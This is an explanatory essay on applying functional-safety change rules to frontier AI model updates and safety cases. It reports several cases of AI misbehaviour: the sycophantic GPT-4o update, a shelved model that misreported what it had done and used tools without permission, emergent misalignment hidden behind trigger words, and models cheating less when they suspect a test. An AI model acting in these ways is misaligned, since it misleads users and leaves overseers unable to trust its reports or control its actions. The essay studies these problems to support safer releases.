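OpenAI has expert testers talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because several sets of quantitative results were good, despite the testers' concerns, which nobody could quantify. It later called this the wrong decision.

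OpenAI withdrew the update in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It could restore that version because it had kept the old weights ready to use.

OpenAI then changed its release process and concluded in its post that no launch is "small". Problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality can now block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. OpenAI also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional trial phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

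This update would not have met any of the capability triggers, since GPT-4o had not become more dangerous in biology or hacking. The Code of Practice did not yet exist, but it might have covered the update better because it mentions propensities. OpenAI would first have had to recognise that the propensity had changed, though, and it had no test for that.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped a release before it reached users. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), notes that OpenAI had already slowed GPT-6 Astra's release for more safety testing. OpenAI planned to launch its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

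On 28 September Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the launch was off. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas:

- **Deception:** it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
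- **Scope authorisation:** it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had decided not to release the model. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

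The model improved overall but got worse in particular respects, which is the pattern of negative flips on a larger scale. The important difference from April 2025 is that OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that regressed, compared the results with the previous version's, and treated them as a reason to stop. However, OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 as a major launch with its own number, so the decision is weaker evidence about updates released under an existing name, as the GPT-4o update was.

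Shelving a model keeps it from customers but does not by itself stop employees from using it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, and the blocking evaluation before internal use is meant to ensure this.

Anthropic went further two months later and paused the general release of new advanced models altogether so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's policy permits a pause at any time but rarely requires one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

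### Building a product on a model supplied over a network

Suppose a firm sells a tool that shows operators at a chemical plant which alarm to deal with first. The tool sends each batch of alarm messages over the internet to a frontier model, which picks the alarm. The firm has tested the tool on 3,000 recorded incidents, but it does not have the model's weights, so the results are useful only while the supplier keeps running the same model.

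The firm first decides which model name to put in its requests. Suppliers commonly offer a general name that points to the latest version and a dated name for one fixed version, and choosing the dated one is called version pinning. Performance can change a lot between versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two dated versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 percent of the time and the June version 51 percent, about the same as random guessing. A product that used the general name would have switched from the March version to the June version without any action by its maker.

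Whether a dated model name keeps referring to the same model depends on the supplier's policy. In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected requests for the March preview to it, even though the old name contained the March date. Google had labelled both as previews, which come with weaker promises than stable versions, so a safety-related product should not depend on a preview.

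A pinned model version can still behave differently from week to week, because pinning fixes the weights but not the hardware and software that run them. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different use, affecting 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic had not changed the model, and its evaluations did not clearly reveal the problem. The alarm firm could look for such faults by sending the model a fixed set of test incidents every day and comparing its answers with stored ones, allowing for normal variation between runs.

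Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the version. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It announced the retirement of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 13 August that year and switched them off on 28 October, 76 days later. In that time the alarm firm would have to choose a replacement, adjust its prompts, rerun the 3,000 incidents, update its safety case, obtain any approval it needs and install the result at every plant. That is a tight schedule if updating a safety case for one bug fix can take more than two weeks, as the Chalmers thesis on automotive software reports.

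The firm should run the old and new versions side by side while it can still access both. Once the old version is withdrawn, the firm can find negative flips only on inputs for which it stored the old answers. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give customers continued access to them.

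The firm may also be able to choose what happens on the retirement date. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has let customers choose between an automatic upgrade and none. The upgrade keeps the alarm tool working, but on a model the firm may never have tested, whereas requests start to fail if there is no upgrade. Failure is probably safer for this tool, provided the display clearly shows the fault and the operators can still work from the ordinary alarm list.

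The law entitles the firm to some information about the model but little notice of changes. The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep their model documentation up to date and to provide information requested by companies building on the model, normally within 14 days. It does not require advance notice of a new system prompt, a retrained classifier or a retirement. The firm has to negotiate for that notice in its contract, which may be difficult for a small customer of a very large supplier. If it instead ran a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, it would control the version and the retirement date but would have to maintain the safeguards itself.

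## Applying functional safety change rules to frontier models

The alarm firm can apply most of IEC 61508's change procedure to its own product, because the tool does one job at a known kind of plant. The firm's model supplier has a harder task, because millions of people use the model for any purpose they choose, and an update can change the answers all of them get. The table compares the two cases, element by element.

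| Element of change control | Product built on one fixed version | General release of a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined safety function | Carries over, if the designers give the product one | Fails for the model; carries over with changes for safeguards around it |
| Bounded operating domain | Carries over | Fails |
| Hazard list | Carries over | Carries over with changes |
| Impact analysis | Request and records carry over; fails as a reason to skip tests | Same |
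| Regression validation | Carries over with changes | Carries over with changes |
| Re-approval | Carries over | Carries over with changes |

### Safety functions, operating domains and hazard lists

A chat model has no safety function in the IEC 61508 sense, because it controls no particular equipment and an aim such as "be harmless" specifies neither a hazardous event nor a safe state. A safeguard such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with nerve agents comes closer, because it has a defined trigger and action, and its developer can measure how often it fails to block such requests.

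The SIL bands still do not fit such a classifier well. They are based on the assumption that demands do not depend on the function's weaknesses, but attackers search for wording that the classifier misses and then share it. A classifier that misses 1 test request in 1,000 may miss every request from someone who has found such wording.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that the capability levels frontier developers set for themselves may be analogous to SILs. However, a SIL limits how often a function may fail, while a capability level describes how much harm a model could do and what safeguards it needs as a result. A developer can follow a framework based on capability levels without stating an acceptable failure rate.

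The change rules fail most clearly on the operating domain. Feakins and colleagues quote the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which covers "a given application in a given operating environment", and a general release has neither. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that a model's behaviour depends heavily on prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' workflows, most of which the developer does not choose. The alarm firm, by contrast, can limit what its model receives by rejecting any input that is not an alarm message from a listed sensor, but a retrained model may still rank the same alarms differently.

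Frontier developers' frameworks already contain short hazard lists, covering risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but making such a list complete is difficult. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that none of the existing pre-release tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and added monitoring before it restored limited access. This is how a hazard log should work, but OpenAI found the hazards only after people had started using the model.

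Developers also have to decide what counts as a hazard. Some frontier safety cases cover only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale. Under that cutoff, the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 might never have appeared in the hazard log.

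At the other extreme, they point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction would make the calculated risk infinite. They answer with the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This does not fully solve the problem, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so someone still has to put a finite figure on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

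### The class and level of a frontier model in a safety role

Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a frontier model that stopped the blade by itself would be at usage level A1. The alarm tool would be at A2 if the plant's safety case relies on operators responding to alarms, because it would then be part of a safety function but would not make decisions automatically. If the safety case does not rely on operators, the tool would probably be at level C, since a poor ranking could still make the certified trip act more often.

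The technology class is more debatable. The best argument for Class II, where additional methods can give enough assurance, is statistical. The firm could freeze one version, have it choose its answer from a list, and test it on 3,000 representative incidents. If the model handled all of them correctly, it would match the SIL 2 count for a function that rarely has to act.

But TR 5469 treats such results as only one part of the justification, and the other parts are missing. The firm cannot show that the training data covered the plant's hazards, because it has never seen the data and the supplier did not collect it for that purpose. It also cannot easily tell when an alarm message is unlike anything in the training data, and it does not control how long the tested version stays available.

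The model therefore fits better in Class III, where no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. TR 5469's example table then permits it only at level D, isolated from the safety function. The plant could use it to summarise last week's alarms for a report, but not to rank today's alarms.

### Why impact analysis cannot limit the retesting

Experiments on language models suggest that, after even a small update, engineers can rarely identify behaviour that is safe to leave untested.

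In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that received a 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
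| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

In the first row, the number of instructions with the worst score rose from 18 to 105, so at least 87 of the 330 were negative flips. Some categories, including malware and fraud, were consistently more vulnerable than others. Mixing 500 examples of safe responses into the Alpaca data reduced the rate only to 19.7 percent, and 1,000 examples did no better. These models are long out of date, and newer ones may be less affected. But an engineer who read the Alpaca data would have had no reason to list malware as an affected area.

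Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reports tests in which models answered eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and another model judged the answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave them 20 percent of the time, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 percent of the time. Weaker models barely showed the effect.

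The control experiments matter most for impact analysis. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This second dataset differed from the one that caused misalignment only in the user's request, so an engineer who scanned the code for flaws would have predicted the same result for both.

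Betley and colleagues also found that the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they might have passed the test that Qi and colleagues used. In some experiments, the misaligned behaviour appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger word, which a tester would have to guess. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

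Screening the data more thoroughly helps only up to a point. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated number sequences. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still misalign another model. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

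In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use such a method to prioritise tests, but it would need to be far more reliable to justify skipping any.

### Regression validation and re-approval

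If the developer cannot leave anything out, it has to repeat every test, but this is less of a burden than for a car because most tests of a language model run automatically. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. Only the fixed tests are regression validation in the usual sense.

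A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so a passed test may be weak evidence of how the deployed model will behave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which adding one line saying the task measured behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent in Fable 5.1.

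These figures come from one artificial task, but they show a problem for any comparison of versions. The update appears to reduce cheating by 23 percentage points without the extra line and by 46 with it. Test scores can also be too low. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, whether right or wrong, did. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every score is too good.

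One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. In deployment simulation, the developer takes the openings of real conversations, lets the new model continue them, and checks the results for known kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares this method with assuming that the old version's rate still holds. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better estimate in 8 of 11 cases. During simulation, models also suspected they were being tested about as often as they do in real use. OpenAI notes that the method covers only risks common enough to appear in current traffic, so developers still need targeted tests for rare and severe ones.

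Re-approval also carries over to frontier models, but it has to happen earlier. A retrained blade network cannot hurt anyone until the manufacturer installs it, whereas a frontier model can cause harm inside the company during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in this because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the point about timing still holds.

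For most updates, the developer still grants re-approval. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements.

### Safety cases that change with the model

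Several researchers have proposed safety cases that developers revise throughout a model's life. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) describes a system that partly automates the revision. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the system links the safety case's claims to live measurements through safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 also uses for autonomous products.

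In the cyberattack demonstration, a claim might state that a model solves less than a fifth of a set of hacking exercises. The system would store the latest result with the claim and flag the claim if an update pushed the result over the limit. It could also flag the claim if a better way of prompting the old version did so. This works for numerical claims, but experts still have to judge whether the exercises resemble what real attackers do.

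Lee and colleagues propose a reusable "continuous-evolution pattern" for the argument itself. The top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Three arguments support it:

- The developer followed a formal change-control procedure and can return to the earlier version.
- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version or from an alternative system.
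- The safety performance indicators stay within limits that the developer set in advance.

Records of the revalidation and approval complete the case. The pattern fits the IEC 61508 procedure well, but the second argument is weak. Suppose the old version fails 6 of 300 safety tests and the new one fails 12 of another 300. Failures have doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant, since one this large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. The fewer tests a developer runs, the easier it is to pass. Lee and colleagues use a better rule elsewhere in the paper, which requires a developer to show with stated confidence that any decline is smaller than a set margin. The developer should also compare each version with the original, as the FDA asks for medical devices, so that small losses cannot add up.

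Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-engineering tradition, raise a more basic objection. They argue that frontier safety cases use the field's terms but not its methods. Most such cases try to justify one decision to deploy, largely by reporting that tests found no problems. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced risk at each stage of its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want a frontier safety case to cover the model from the start of development to its retirement, supported by a hazard log and a record of each decision to reduce or accept a risk.

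The example from Feakins and colleagues covers deceptive behaviour and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The safety case would record why the developer filtered certain data or chose a training method, so after a retrain the team could check whether those reasons still apply. But the example does not follow a model through an update, and much of its evidence is published research rather than results for a particular system. Feakins and colleagues also accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for frontier models.

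### Updating a model whose safety case rests on inability

The simplest frontier safety case argues that a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm. In 2024, AISI considered this argument sufficient for certain severe risks, including irreversible loss of control, because models lacked the necessary abilities. The argument no longer works for every risk. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, so a safety case for that model could not claim that it is incapable of a serious cyberattack. The claim might still hold for a smaller model.

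*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety claim into risk models (ways someone could use the AI to cause harm), proxy tasks that stand in for the steps involved, and results on those tasks. Suppose a developer uses this structure to argue that a small coding model gives an unskilled attacker no material help in breaking into a company's network. The evidence is that the model solved 2 of 40 hacking exercises, and that untrained volunteers did no better with it than without it.

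The developer then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 examples of repaired bugs. The purpose is harmless, but finding a bug is also the first step in exploiting it.

| Claim | Status after the update | Work needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unskilled attacker gets no material help | Lapses | Restore the claims below |
| The risk models cover the main routes of attack | Cheap recheck | Experts look for routes that bug-finding opens up |
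| The 40 exercises represent those routes | Cheap recheck; new evidence for any added route | Write new exercises where needed |
| The model solves less than 20 percent of such exercises | Lapses; cheap recheck | Rerun the exercises automatically |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Lapses; needs new evidence | Try new prompts, tools and further training |
| Volunteers do no better with the model | Lapses; needs new evidence | Repeat the study with new volunteers |
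| Customers cannot download or fine-tune the model | Stands | Confirm the settings |

The developer reruns the exercises and the new version solves 5 of 40, or 12.5 percent. If the exercises are a random sample of the relevant tasks, the upper 95 percent confidence bound is about 25 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the old version. The claim that held for the old version therefore does not yet hold for the new one, even though the observed rate is well below the limit. If the new version solved the same share of 120 exercises, the bound would fall to about 19 percent and the claim would hold again.

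More exercises would not settle whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. Prompts tuned to the old version may work poorly on the new one, and a model that recognises the test may not perform at its full ability. Goemans and colleagues write that perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases is uncertainty about how many evaluation setups are enough. The volunteer study takes longest because it needs people who have not already practised on the exercises.

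Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's refusals, as in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. An argument based purely on inability would still hold, because it doesn't rely on refusals. But if the new version exceeds the limit, the developer would have to argue that safeguards prevent misuse, and could not assume that the refusals still work. It would need to test them, along with any classifiers and monitoring, and write a largely new safety case. Software that updates the numbers in the old argument could report that the argument had failed, but could not write the new one.

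### Discipline and speed

The GPT-4o update illustrates what functional safety discipline could add. A hazard log that linked each known hazard to a test would have shown before the release that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, supporters also value safety cases because they make reasoning explicit and place the burden on the developer. The researchers who replied to its survey disagreed about whether safety cases would have a strong positive influence.

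Some critics think the assumptions of functional safety do not fit frontier models. Functional safety starts from a specification, but developers discover much of what a frontier model can do only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that because these systems are opaque and open-ended, it is hard to claim that any safety analysis is complete. A formal safety case may therefore give false confidence. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

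Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to look for evidence that favors release and not for evidence against it, whatever the document is called. A risk report that presents the evidence on both sides may be more honest, if it ties each result to the model version that produced it.

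A more practical objection is that these rules would slow releases. If a developer needs two weeks to revise its safety case before it can fix a published jailbreak, users stay exposed for those two weeks. OpenAI also concluded from its long-running model that iterative deployment is valuable, because limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Slower releases would delay the discovery of such failures, although OpenAI did stop and rebuild its tests before it restored access.

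Developers can avoid much of the delay by requiring less testing before deployment for some fixes than for others. A retrained classifier may miss some requests that the old one caught. If the developer runs both and blocks a request when either flags it, the pair catches everything the old one did. The main drawbacks are extra computing and more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, together they block at most 2 percent. The developer can install the new classifier within hours and wait for full testing before deciding whether to remove the old one.

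No such arrangement exists for the main model's weights, where a fix for one behaviour can damage another. If an update goes wrong, the fastest safe response is usually to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That version already has test results and a record in service. If the previous version had the same fault, the developer has to choose between a known fault and an incompletely tested fix. It can limit exposure by releasing the fix to a few users first or switching off the affected feature until the tests are finished.
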